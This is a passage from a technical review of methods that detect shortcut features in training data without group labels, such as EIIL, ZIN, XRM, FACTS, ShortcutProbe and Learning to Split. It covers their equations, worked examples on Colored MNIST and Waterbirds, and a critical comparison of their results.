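An image gets a weight of 0.01 if the small network assigns 99% probability to the correct class, and 0.5 if it assigns 50%. The method then rescales the weights to sum to 1 within each training batch.

Dagaev and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by training a binary classifier for each of the 45 pairs of classes. They added a shortcut to a random 30% of the training images in each class. The "local" shortcut was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The "global" shortcut was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class. The small network had one convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a classification layer. The large network was a 56-layer ResNet.

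With the local shortcut, a simple classifier used an image's weight to predict whether the image contained the shortcut, and was right 91.5% of the time. When the weights came from a large network instead, accuracy was 70.0%. Always answering "no shortcut" would score the same, because 70% of the images had none, so the large network's weights didn't help find the shortcut images. The results for the global shortcut were almost identical (90.4% and 70.0%).

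After ordinary training, the large network did very well on test images with the usual shortcut and badly when Dagaev and colleagues swapped the shortcuts between the classes. After training on images weighted using the small network, its accuracy was similarly high with the usual shortcut, a swapped one or none. The method helped less on easy pairs such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network could learn real differences between the classes, so the weighting suppressed useful images. Dagaev and colleagues offer no procedure that guarantees the right network size.

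If a small network does nearly as well as a large one on a hard task, that is also a reason to look for a shortcut, even before anyone collects mistakes. On ordinary images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a small network scored 8.5% and a larger one 41.4%. When Dagaev and colleagues gave each class its own texture, the scores rose to 70.1% and 88.0%.

The idea also works for text. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained a weak language model on MNLI and examined the 1,000 training examples it got wrong most confidently. Those examples showed two known shortcuts: treating negation words as a sign of contradiction, and many shared words as a sign of entailment.

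### Environment inference

JTT and the small-network method produce weights. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, instead divide the training set into two environments and pass them to a method that requires environments, such as IRM or group DRO. Their method, EIIL, has four steps:

1. Train a reference classifier and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1. Start from random values and adjust them to make the frozen classifier violate the invariance principle as much as possible.
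3. Draw each example's environment according to $q_i$.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments.

The second step uses the penalty from IRM. Let $f(x)$ be the reference classifier's score, the log-odds it gives to label 1, and multiply it by a number $w$. If $f$ suits an environment, changing $w$ slightly from 1 does not lower the loss there, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero. IRM trains a model to make this derivative small in every environment. EIIL keeps the model fixed and searches for environments that make it large. With $N$ examples, the two environments have the losses

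$$\tilde R_1(w, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i\, \ell(w f(x_i), y_i), \qquad \tilde R_2(w, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (1 - q_i)\, \ell(w f(x_i), y_i)$$

and the search solves

$$\max_{q}\; \left|\frac{\partial \tilde R_1}{\partial w}\right| + \left|\frac{\partial \tilde R_2}{\partial w}\right| \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

On the merged training data of Colored MNIST, where colour matches the label 85% of the time, a classifier that uses only colour has a score of $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ in favour of the label that the colour indicates. Each example contributes $(p - y) f(x)$ to the derivative, where $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1 and $y$ is 0 or 1. This contribution is −0.26 for every correct prediction and +1.47 for every wrong one. The contributions cancel over the whole dataset, because $0.85 \times 0.26$ and $0.15 \times 1.47$ are both about 0.22, and they also cancel in each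 part of a random split. If all the correct predictions go into one environment and all the wrong ones into the other, nothing cancels within either environment, and each derivative reaches its largest possible size, 0.22.

The same reasoning applies to any binary classifier trained with the usual logistic loss. Correct predictions always contribute negative terms and wrong ones positive terms, so putting them in separate environments maximises the objective, whatever features the classifier uses. When the search reaches this maximum, one of EIIL's environments contains the reference classifier's correct predictions and the other contains its mistake set.

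### Proposition 1

Creager and colleagues prove a related result directly from the invariance principle. They measure how far two environments violate it by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x \big|\, \mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x), e_1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x), e_2] \,\big|$$

This is the average difference between the environments in how common label 1 is among examples with the same score. Let $z$ be a binary shortcut. Proposition 1 has two parts:

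- If the label agrees with $z$ more often in one environment than in the other, a classifier that uses only $z$ violates the invariance principle as much as possible.
- If the classifier uses only $z$, the environments that violate the principle most are $e_1 = \{y = z\}$ and $e_2 = \{y \neq z\}$.

A shortcut-only classifier predicts $z$, so it is right when $y = z$ and wrong when $y \neq z$. Among the examples for which it predicts 1, every label is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. When it predicts 0, the labels are reversed. The difference is 1 in both cases, so $\Delta = 1$, the highest value possible with binary labels. For the original Colored MNIST environments, where colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time, $\Delta$ is only 0.1, so the inferred environments expose the shortcut much more clearly.

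However, the maximum is not unique. Putting all examples with label 1 in one environment and all examples with label 0 in the other also gives $\Delta = 1$ for any classifier, and reveals nothing about the shortcut. The derivative objective rules out this split in the colour example, because the terms cancel within each label. It cannot rule it out if the reference classifier predicts the same label for everything, because the examples it classifies correctly then all have one label and those it misclassifies all have the other.

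### Results and the choice of reference classifier

Creager and colleagues used IRM for the final training on Colored MNIST and group DRO on the other two datasets. The table gives test accuracy for Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | With known environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
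| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |

EIIL's lead over IRM on Colored MNIST is about as large as the variation between runs, but matching IRM is still a good result because EIIL isn't given the environments.

A model can score highly on this test set while still relying on colour, as LfF did. With its default setting, LfF reached 90.0% test accuracy. A model that used only the digit should not be able to exceed 75%, because the digit matches the label only 75% of the time. LfF had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour indicated, which works in the test environment because the colour usually misleads there. Its training accuracy was 15.0%.

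Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST to change what the reference classifier learned. With few flipped labels, the digit predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM learns the digit. EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20% it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. EIIL did well at every share of flipped labels when they replaced the reference classifier with a hand-coded one that used only colour. The failures therefore came from the reference classifier, and are the same reversal that affects outright errors in Predict then Interpolate.

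Creager and colleagues trained the reference classifier on Waterbirds for one epoch. Most landbirds on water and waterbirds on land ended up in the same inferred environment. Longer training gave worse results. They attribute this to networks learning the background early and the differences between groups shrinking later.

The CivilComments result is weaker evidence than it looks. Creager and colleagues chose the reference classifier by the final model's worst-group accuracy on validation data, and the chosen classifier predicted the same label for every comment. Its mistakes were all the comments with the other label, so EIIL became group DRO with the two labels as groups. The gain of 5.4 points over ERM came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, and the inferred environments contained no information about demographic groups. Liu and colleagues report that label balancing does about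 as well as group DRO on this dataset, which casts doubt on JTT's gain there too.

This split violates the label-balance condition of Chen and colleagues, who proposed a correction. They group examples by the reference classifier's prediction, using statistical tests to form groups in which that prediction is independent of the label. They then reweight the examples so that each group has the same proportion of labels. In their experiments, their method generalised better than EIIL on images and text, but it still requires a reference classifier that captures the shortcut.

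### Two causal models of the same data

The main objection to all of these methods is that a single dataset of inputs and labels does not determine which feature is the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, demonstrate this with two ways of generating the same data. In 10,000 images from the merged training environments of Colored MNIST, the expected counts are:

| | Digit matches label | Digit contradicts label |
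|---|---|---|
| Colour matches label | 6,375 | 2,125 |
| Colour contradicts label | 1,125 | 375 |

Colored MNIST produces these counts with the digit as the core feature and colour as the shortcut. The merged environments would produce the same counts if colour were the core feature, determining the label with 15% of labels flipped, and the digit matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

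A classifier that uses only colour makes the same 1,500 mistakes in both cases, and a model that uses the digit does much better on those examples. For Colored MNIST, the test correctly identifies colour as the shortcut. In the second case, the mistakes are the flipped labels, so the test rejects the colour model even though it is the better one. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, because their distributions are identical.

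Lin and colleagues built a dataset, MCOLOR, to represent the second case. The digit matches the label in only 10% of its test examples. The table gives test accuracies.

| Method | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL removes the model's reliance on colour in both cases, although it should do so in only one. IRM does well on both because the original environments show which relation changes. Theorem 1 of the paper generalises the example by showing that, for any merged distribution of this kind, some other causal model produces the same distribution but has at least one of the original shortcuts as a core feature.

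Every method therefore has to add an assumption. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the methods without group annotations in these terms, as relying on assumptions about the shortcut and about what learning algorithms tend to learn. The assumptions differ in detail:

| Method | What it assumes about the shortcut | What the user has to supply |
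|---|---|---|
| JTT | ERM learns it within $T$ epochs, before the core feature | a small validation set with group labels |
| Small network | a small network can learn it but cannot learn the core feature | a suitable network size |
| EIIL | the reference classifier relies mainly on it | a suitable reference classifier |
| ZIN | its relation to the label changes with some recorded variable, while the core feature's does not | that variable, such as time or place |

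Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, also searches for the environments that most violate invariance, but it assigns examples to them using only the recorded variable. EIIL can assign every example freely, so its environments can depend on the label, which may make even the core feature seem unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the core features if their relation to the label stays the same however the variable divides the data, and if, for each shortcut, at least one division exposes it.

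In Lin and colleagues' experiments, EIIL sometimes did worse than ERM. When models trained on houses built up to 1950 predicted the prices of newer ones, the mean squared error was 0.96 for EIIL, 0.48 for ERM and 0.33 for ZIN, which used the year of construction. EIIL did better than ERM at classifying land cover in satellite images, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. Its accuracy was 64.8%, against 58.3% for ERM and 66.1% for ZIN with location. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's first stage happened to learn the shortcut in the land cover task. ZIN depends just as much on a good choice of variables. For recognising smiles in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut, its worst test accuracy was 67.3% when it used seven recorded attributes but 47.6%, the same as ERM, when it used only one.

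Even when the environments are given rather than inferred, they may not be enough to identify the core features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment, identifying the core features can be impossible even with unlimited data. In one of their settings, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of examples needed. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

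### Are shortcuts learned first?

Researchers usually defend methods based on mistakes by arguing that shortcuts tend to be simpler than core features and that networks learn simple features first. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes shortcuts as simpler when it sets out the problem, but concedes that the two kinds of feature cannot be distinguished using the inputs alone. In his thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), Creager argues that insofar as standard training tends to learn shortcuts, researchers can use that tendency to find splits that expose them.

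There is some theory behind the claim about the order of learning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of the data, a network initially learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature in the input, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the shortcut agrees 85% of the time, $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.7, so the shortcut has to be at least 1.43 times as strong as the core feature.

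*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains the preference for simple features by the total length of a description of the model and the data. A complex feature makes the model longer to describe, but its better predictions shorten the description of the data. With few examples, this saving in length is too small to offset the longer model description, so the model learns the simple feature. With more examples, the complex feature can give a shorter total. On this account, the amount of training data also affects whether a reference classifier relies on the shortcut.

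These results make it reasonable to expect an early or small classifier to rely on a simple feature, but they do not establish that the feature is a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues hold that all shortcuts are simple, which does not imply that all simple features are shortcuts, and they accept that nobody can identify a shortcut with complete confidence. Their argument is most convincing for tasks such as reading medical scans, where a one-layer network should not be able to succeed. In MCOLOR, the simple feature is the correct one, but someone who knows only the images and labels cannot tell that it is.

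## Making the reference classifier more biased: cross-risk minimization and FACTS

Early stopping and small networks are meant to keep the reference classifier from learning anything except the shortcut. Several later methods change the training itself so that the classifier relies on the shortcut more than it would after ordinary training.

Cross-risk minimization and FACTS make the reference classifier more biased because an accurate classifier is a poor detector of shortcuts. It makes few mistakes on its training data, and if it has learned part of the core feature, it also gets many new shortcut-conflicting examples right. Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of an ERM network that scores 62% on the worst group of Waterbirds, so it would classify more than half of that group correctly. The images it gets wrong are probably hard for other reasons too, such as the bird being small or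 partly hidden. A target model could fail on them without using the background.

Early stopping avoids this only if the timing is right. On Waterbirds, group DRO with environments inferred by earlier methods reached a worst-group accuracy of 79% when training of the first network stopped at the best moment, and 68% without early stopping. Pezeshki and colleagues object that finding that moment requires group labels, and that anyone who has them could instead use them to retrain the last layer of a network, which already gives excellent worst-group accuracy.

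Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, add that the few shortcut-conflicting examples act like mislabelled data for a network meant to learn the shortcut, and that the network memorises them within a few epochs. They therefore train an image generator on each class of the biased data, expecting it to produce mostly typical images, such as waterbirds on water. The reference classifier trains only on these generated images and then classifies the real ones, so it cannot have memorised the exceptions among them.

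### Cross-risk minimization

Cross-risk minimization (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, uses only the original training data. It trains two networks, called twins, at the same time:

1. Assign each training example at random to twin A or twin B. Each twin trains only on its own half.
2. At every training step, let each twin also predict the labels of the other's half.
3. Where a prediction disagrees with the label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that grows with the twin's confidence. The other twin then trains on the new label.
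4. After training, go back to the original labels. Put an example in one environment if either twin gets it wrong, and in the other if both get it right.

If there are $n$ classes and a twin gives its top prediction the probability $p$, the label flips with probability

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With two classes this is $2p - 1$, which is 0 for a pure guess and 1 for complete certainty. Untrained networks therefore flip few labels. The formula for the environments is

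$$e(x, y) = \mathbb{1}\left[f_A(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; f_B(x) \neq y\right]$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the twins' predictions, and $e = 1$ marks the mistake set.

Suppose A's half contains an image of a waterbird on land. B has not trained on this image, but it has learned from its own half that land usually means landbird, so it gives "landbird" a probability of 95%. The image's label then flips to "landbird" with probability 0.9. If it flips, A trains on the image as a landbird and has one fewer exception to memorise, and land becomes a slightly better predictor of "landbird" in A's half. A then makes more confident mistakes about the waterbirds on land in B's half, and their labels flip too. By the end, both twins classify the bird as a landbird. Its original label is "waterbird", so it goes into the mistake set. A landbird on land keeps its label throughout, because the confident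 prediction agrees with it.

On Waterbirds, the flips in cross-risk minimization (XRM) affected almost only the two groups in which bird and background conflict, and no landbird on land entered the mistake set. More than half of the images in the error set of Just Train Twice (JTT) were waterbirds on water. XRM's loss weights the classes equally, which may explain part of the difference, since Liu and colleagues suspected that label imbalance had brought those waterbirds into JTT's set. XRM's set is therefore better for testing a target model. It can also include validation images, which the target model could not have memorised.

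To choose XRM's settings, such as the learning rate, Pezeshki and colleagues train the twins with ten random combinations and keep the one with the most flipped labels at the end. Each flip marks an example that a twin confidently got wrong without having trained on it, so they treat a high count as a sign of reliance on the shortcut. They discard any combination for which every example of one class is a mistake, as happened with environment inference (EIIL) on CivilComments. In a search over learning rates and weight decay on Waterbirds, the combination with the most flips led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. They choose the final model's settings by its accuracy on the inferred groups of the validation set, so no step uses human group labels.

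Pezeshki and colleagues also depart from the small-network approach by recommending that the twins have the same architecture as the final model, on the grounds that different models learn different shortcuts.

### Results against human annotations and earlier methods

The table gives the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with groups from three sources, as printed in the conference version of the paper.

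| Dataset | Class labels only | XRM | Human annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.7% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 67.8% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| MNLI | 68.9% | 72.8% | 75.3% |
| CivilComments | 65.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 10.0% | 69.5% | 10.2% |

On the first four datasets, XRM averages 79.4%, compared with 81.4% for human annotations. In another version of the paper, the averages are 80.4% and 80.5%, and XRM is slightly ahead on Waterbirds and CelebA. Pezeshki and colleagues describe XRM's performance as oracle-level. Across all seven of their datasets, XRM averages 77.3%, compared with 70.8% for human annotations, but it leads only because of Colored MNIST, where the human annotations are the two original environments and group DRO fails when it uses them.

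Among methods that use no group labels even for validation, JTT averaged 58.9% on the first four datasets and Learning from Failure 56.9%. The paper calls JTT the runner-up, but its table lists BAM higher, at 79.8%. BAM also amplifies bias, by giving each training example an auxiliary variable during the first training run. With human group labels for validation, JTT reached 76.2%. Most of these figures come from the methods' original papers, so small differences mean little.

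Pezeshki and colleagues also tried XRM on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained on three styles, tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each style. With a training method that aligns features across environments, the lowest test accuracy was 77.7% using the true styles as environments and 77.3% using XRM's environments. A random split gave 71.6% and ERM 72.6%. XRM's environments often had little to do with style. For instance, when photographs were the test style, XRM put all the dogs in one environment, whether they were painted, drawn or sketched. Inferred environments can evidently help training even when they don't match any that a person would have recorded.

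### FACTS: amplify, then look for slices

XRM divides the data in two, but a class can have several kinds of exception. FACTS ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice") tries to separate them. In *FACTS* (2023), Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues built their hardest tests from NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. They used six classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, and paired each context with one class in 75%, 90% or 95% of cases. Each class then has five rare contexts, which makes 30 shortcut-conflicting groups, or slices, to find.

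For the amplification they use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes a network towards simple solutions. They train a network at several strengths $\lambda$ of the penalty and keep each one at its peak training accuracy. To choose among them without group labels, they measure how much the probability of the correct label varies within a class:

$$\sigma(\lambda) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{Y}} \mathrm{Var}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\left[p_\lambda(y \mid x)\right]$$

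Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes, $D_c$ the examples of class $c$, and $p_\lambda(y \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If a network has memorised every image, $p_\lambda(y \mid x)$ is near 1 for all of them and the variance is close to 0. If a network relies only on a context that fits 95% of a class, $p_\lambda(y \mid x)$ is near 1 for those images and near 0 for the others, so the variance is about $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. On the 95% version of NICO++, the variance was highest at a weight decay of 1.0, where it reached 0.023, and was 0.011 or less at the five other strengths. The network trained at 1.0 was also the best at ranking shortcut-conflicting images ahead of the rest.

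Yenamandra and colleagues next sort the validation images of each class into 36 clusters. They use the amplified network's outputs together with embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, so that images in a cluster have similar predictions and similar content. A person then looks at the ten most typical images from each of the clusters with the lowest accuracy. For birds, which usually appeared on grass, the two worst clusters showed birds on water (21% accuracy) and birds at sunset (22%). A cluster of birds on grass had 100% accuracy.

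The main measure is Precision@10. It takes the cluster that best fits each true slice, computes the share of that cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the slice, and averages this share over all slices. The table compares FACTS with Failure Directions, which looks for a single direction of error per class, and Domino, which clusters the images using an ordinary ERM model's predictions.

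| Dataset | Failure Directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

FACTS has no advantage over Domino on Waterbirds and CelebA, where each class has at most one rare group, but it more than doubles Domino's score on NICO++. This score is optimistic because it uses the true slices, which a user would not have, to pick the best of many clusters. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore also checked whether sorting clusters by accuracy puts the shortcut-conflicting ones first, and it mostly does (0.97 on a scale up to 1, against 0.92 for Domino). However, on the 95% version of NICO++, the best cluster recovered only 34% of a slice on average.

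On the same data, amplification widened the accuracy gap between typical and shortcut-conflicting training images from 0.001 for the ERM network to 0.23. A network that used only the context would have a gap close to 1, so the amplified network still got many of the exceptions right. This may be why its full outputs are so useful for clustering. When Yenamandra and colleagues used only the predicted label instead, Precision@10 fell from 0.62 to 0.38.

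### ShortcutProbe: mistakes as a way to locate the shortcut

In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), Zheng, Ye and Zhang leave the ERM model as biased as it is and use its mistakes to find the shortcut among its features. For the class "waterbird", they collect images of waterbirds that the model classifies correctly and landbirds that it misclassifies as waterbirds. The two kinds of image have different true labels but get the same prediction, so they reason that whatever the images share, such as water, is a shortcut. They then train a projection that reduces the model's features to a few directions that are enough to produce the prediction "waterbird" for both kinds of image.

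After that, they retrain the model's last layer to minimise

$$\lambda\, \frac{L_{\text{ori}}}{L_{\text{spu}}}$$

$L_{\text{ori}}$ is the loss on the full features with the true labels, and $L_{\text{spu}}$ is the loss when the layer receives only the projected features. The ratio is small when the layer predicts well from the full features and badly from the supposed shortcut. The misclassified images are used again here, this time as training examples with their true labels.

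The reasoning has a gap. A model may mistake a landbird for a waterbird because of its shape, in which case the feature they share is not a shortcut. Zheng and colleagues also treat the higher-loss half of each class as the mistakes, which includes many correct predictions when the model is accurate. They take the images from held-out data. When they used training images instead, most of which the model had learned to classify correctly, the method hardly improved on ERM on Waterbirds.

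The table gives worst-group accuracies. The competing methods, JTT and two that retrain only the last layer, used the same half of the validation data and no group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | Best competing method | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MNLI | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
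| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe did best on all five, but this is only partial evidence that it finds shortcuts. The Waterbirds validation images show each class equally often on land and on water, so retraining on them discourages use of the background anyway. The competitor that reached 90.3% retrained the last layer without looking for a shortcut. The CelebA result is more informative because its validation set has no such balance. On CheXpert, the method still beat a version without the shortcut term when Zheng and colleagues replaced the trained projection with a random one, so some of the benefit does not depend on finding the right feature.

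### Does amplification strengthen the right feature?

XRM and FACTS both assume that the feature they amplify is a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues checked what the twins had learned on Dominoes, a dataset of images that show a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress. The clothing always matches the label, and the digit matches the label in 99% of the training images. When they blanked out the digit, the outputs of an ERM network still varied somewhat with the clothing, while the twins' outputs hardly varied. The twins had therefore learned to use the digit alone, even though the clothing was the better predictor. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with XRM's groups and 85.3% with the true groups, compared with 50.7% for ERM.

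Amplification thus favours the feature that is easier to learn, which in Dominoes is the shortcut. To test what happens when the shortcut is not the easier feature, Pezeshki and colleagues used four versions of Colored MNIST, including Lin and colleagues' MCOLOR, in which colour is the core feature. The table shows how often each feature matches the label in training, then the test accuracies. In each version, the shortcut matches the label in only 10% of the test images.

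| Core feature | Digit matches | Colour matches | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (Colored MNIST) | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Digit | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour (MCOLOR) | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM comes close to the best possible result when the digit is the core feature, but does much worse than ERM when colour is the core feature. The exact figures need some caution, because Colored MNIST and MCOLOR have the same merged training data, so ERM should learn the same thing from both. A model that scores 85% on MCOLOR must follow colour almost always, so it would score about 10% on Colored MNIST, not 37%. The set-ups must have differed, perhaps in the stopping point.

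The number of flipped labels does not reveal the failure. Because the merged data are the same, the twins should flip about as many labels on MCOLOR as on Colored MNIST, but on MCOLOR they flip the wrong ones. CrossSplit, an earlier method by Kim and colleagues, uses a similar pair of networks to find and correct mislabelled examples, so a confident mistake on held-out data can be a sign of either a bad label or a shortcut.

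FACTS makes the same assumption. Yenamandra and colleagues define an attribute as spurious if it is easier to learn than the label and usually occurs with one particular label. Colour in MCOLOR meets both conditions. But FACTS ends by showing its clusters to a person, whereas XRM passes its environments straight to the next round of training. Someone who sees a cluster of misclassified birds at sunset knows that the time of day does not determine whether an animal is a bird, and can also reject a cluster of mislabelled images.

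## Searching for the hardest split: Learning to Split

The methods so far train a reference classifier and then collect its mistakes. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, instead search for the split of a dataset into training and test sets that makes a newly trained classifier generalise worst. The classifier learns a shortcut from the training set, and its errors on the test set reveal that shortcut. Their example is telling samoyeds, a breed of white dog, from polar bears. If the training set contains only bears in snow and dogs on grass, a classifier can label every training image correctly from the background, and it then fails on the bears on grass in the test set.

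### The Splitter and the Predictor

The algorithm uses two networks. The Splitter takes an example together with its label and outputs the probability of placing it in the training part. The Predictor is an ordinary classifier. They take turns:

1. The Splitter divides the data, at random in the first round.
2. A new Predictor trains on the training part with ERM, except for a third of it, which is held out to decide when to stop.
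3. The Predictor classifies the test part.
4. The Splitter trains on the outcome. It learns to send examples like the correctly classified ones to the training part, and examples like the mistakes to the test part.
5. The loop repeats until the generalisation gap stops growing, usually within 50 rounds.

The generalisation gap is the Predictor's accuracy on the held-out third minus its accuracy on the test part. A Predictor that is too weak for the task has low accuracy on both, so the gap stays small. A single classifier's training mistakes don't show whether the classifier is too weak. The Predictor is trained from scratch in every round because it would otherwise retain what it learned from examples in earlier training parts.

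No one can tell the Splitter which division is right, so it learns from whether each prediction was correct. Let $z_i = 1$ mean that example $i$ goes to the training part. The gap loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{gap}} = -\frac{1}{|D^{\text{test}}|}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \log P(z_i = 1 \mid x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \log P(z_i = 0 \mid x_i, y_i)\right]$$

with both sums running over the test part. Bao and Barzilay also considered passing the Predictor's test loss back through its whole training run, which is expensive, and using the gap as a reward for reinforcement learning, which gave too sparse a signal in early trials.

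Suppose there are 500 images of each animal, and 90% of each show the usual background. A random first division puts 750 images in the training part and 250 in the test part, where about 25 have the unusual background. A Predictor that relies on the background gets these 25 wrong and scores 90%. The Splitter can learn from these mistakes to put images whose background disagrees with their label in the test part, so it moves the 75 such images from the training part. If the test part stays at 250 images, it now has 100 unusual images and 150 typical ones, and the training part has 750 typical ones. A new Predictor that uses only the background scores 60% on this test part, while one that recognised the animals would score 100%.

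### Two constraints

Some splits are hard for uninteresting reasons. If almost all the data go into the test part, the Predictor fails because it has seen too few examples. If all the bears go into the training part and all the dogs into the test part, it fails because it has never seen a dog. Bao and Barzilay add a penalty against each:

$$\Omega_1 = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(z)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.75)\big)$$

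$$\Omega_2 = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid z=1)\,\|\,P(y)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid z=0)\,\|\,P(y)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first penalty pulls the training part towards 75% of the data. The second pulls the label proportions in both parts towards those of the whole dataset. The Splitter minimises the unweighted sum $\mathcal{L}^{\text{gap}} + \Omega_1 + \Omega_2$.

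The size penalty is 0.95 when the training part has only 10% of the data but 0.07 when it has 90%, so it mostly prevents tiny training parts. Bao and Barzilay chose 75% as the training part's target share because a study of social conventions suggests that minorities typically make up a quarter of a population. That is a weak reason to expect shortcut-conflicting images to make up a quarter of a dataset, and they make up only 5% of the Waterbirds training set.

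With two equally common labels, $\Omega_2$ reaches its maximum of 1.39 when each label is in its own part. Environment inference (EIIL) split CivilComments this way.

### Why the mistake set is not the split

Bao and Barzilay give two reasons for not simply training one Predictor and using its mistakes as the test part. A mistake set may violate both constraints, as the all-blond one in CelebA did. It also leaves out any shortcut-conflicting examples that the Predictor trained on. In the samoyed example, the first Predictor's mistakes include only 25 of the 100 unusual images. The Splitter can find the other 75 because it is a network, and networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

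Testing a classifier on its own mistakes is also circular. Any classifier scores 0% on them, so the score tells us nothing about that classifier. More generally, *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) notes that for any imperfect classifier, some assignment of examples to groups gives a worst-group accuracy of zero. It therefore calls improving worst-group accuracy without any group information unsolvable in theory. Learning to Split avoids this problem by adding two requirements. A new Predictor trained on the rest of the data must also fail on the test part, and the Splitter must be able to recognise the test examples from their inputs and labels.

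### What the hard splits contain

Bao and Barzilay ran the algorithm on six tasks. Two use beer reviews, with 5,000 for look and 5,000 for aroma. Ratings of different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 0.635, so a classifier could judge a beer's look from what the reviewer wrote about its smell. A third is to predict whether a chemical compound is active in a test on the androgen receptor, using the 12,707 compounds in Tox21. The others are Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour and MNLI. On all six tasks, the generalisation gap was much larger than for a random split, although the two parts of the learned split had similar proportions of labels.

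On MNLI, a standard BERT classifier scored 79.4% on the test part of a random split and 27.8% on the test part of the learned split. It scored 93.6% on the held-out third of the learned training part, 65.8 points higher than on the learned test part. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so the classifier had learned something that led to wrong answers on the learned test part. Negation words partly explain this. Most pairs with such a word were contradictions in the training part but entailments or neutral in the test part.

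But they cannot be the main explanation. Only 3,513 of the 206,175 training pairs have a negation word without being contradictions. If the test part holds about a quarter of the data, the classifier made about 37,000 mistakes there, so these pairs account for less than a tenth of them. The rest remain unexplained, and could come from other shortcuts, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment, or from wrong and ambiguous labels.

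On Waterbirds, the link between landbirds and land was stronger in the learned training part and weaker in the test part. This split was easier to find because Bao and Barzilay merged the training set with the 1,199 validation images, half of which show a bird on the unusual background. The merge raised the share of shortcut-conflicting images from 5% to about 14%.

Tox21 is the most interesting case because nobody planted the shortcut. The Splitter put 58% of the compounds active at the androgen receptor into the training part, but only 17% of those also active in a separate toxicity test called ATAD5. It had no access to the ATAD5 results, so it must have found a related pattern in the chemical structure. A chemist would have to judge whether that pattern is a shortcut, since compounds active in both tests may simply work differently.

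### With and without annotated validation data

To train and tune a more robust model without any annotations of the shortcut, Bao and Barzilay ran group DRO with one group for each combination of label and part. They also used the Splitter to divide the validation data into groups, and chose the model settings with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing group.

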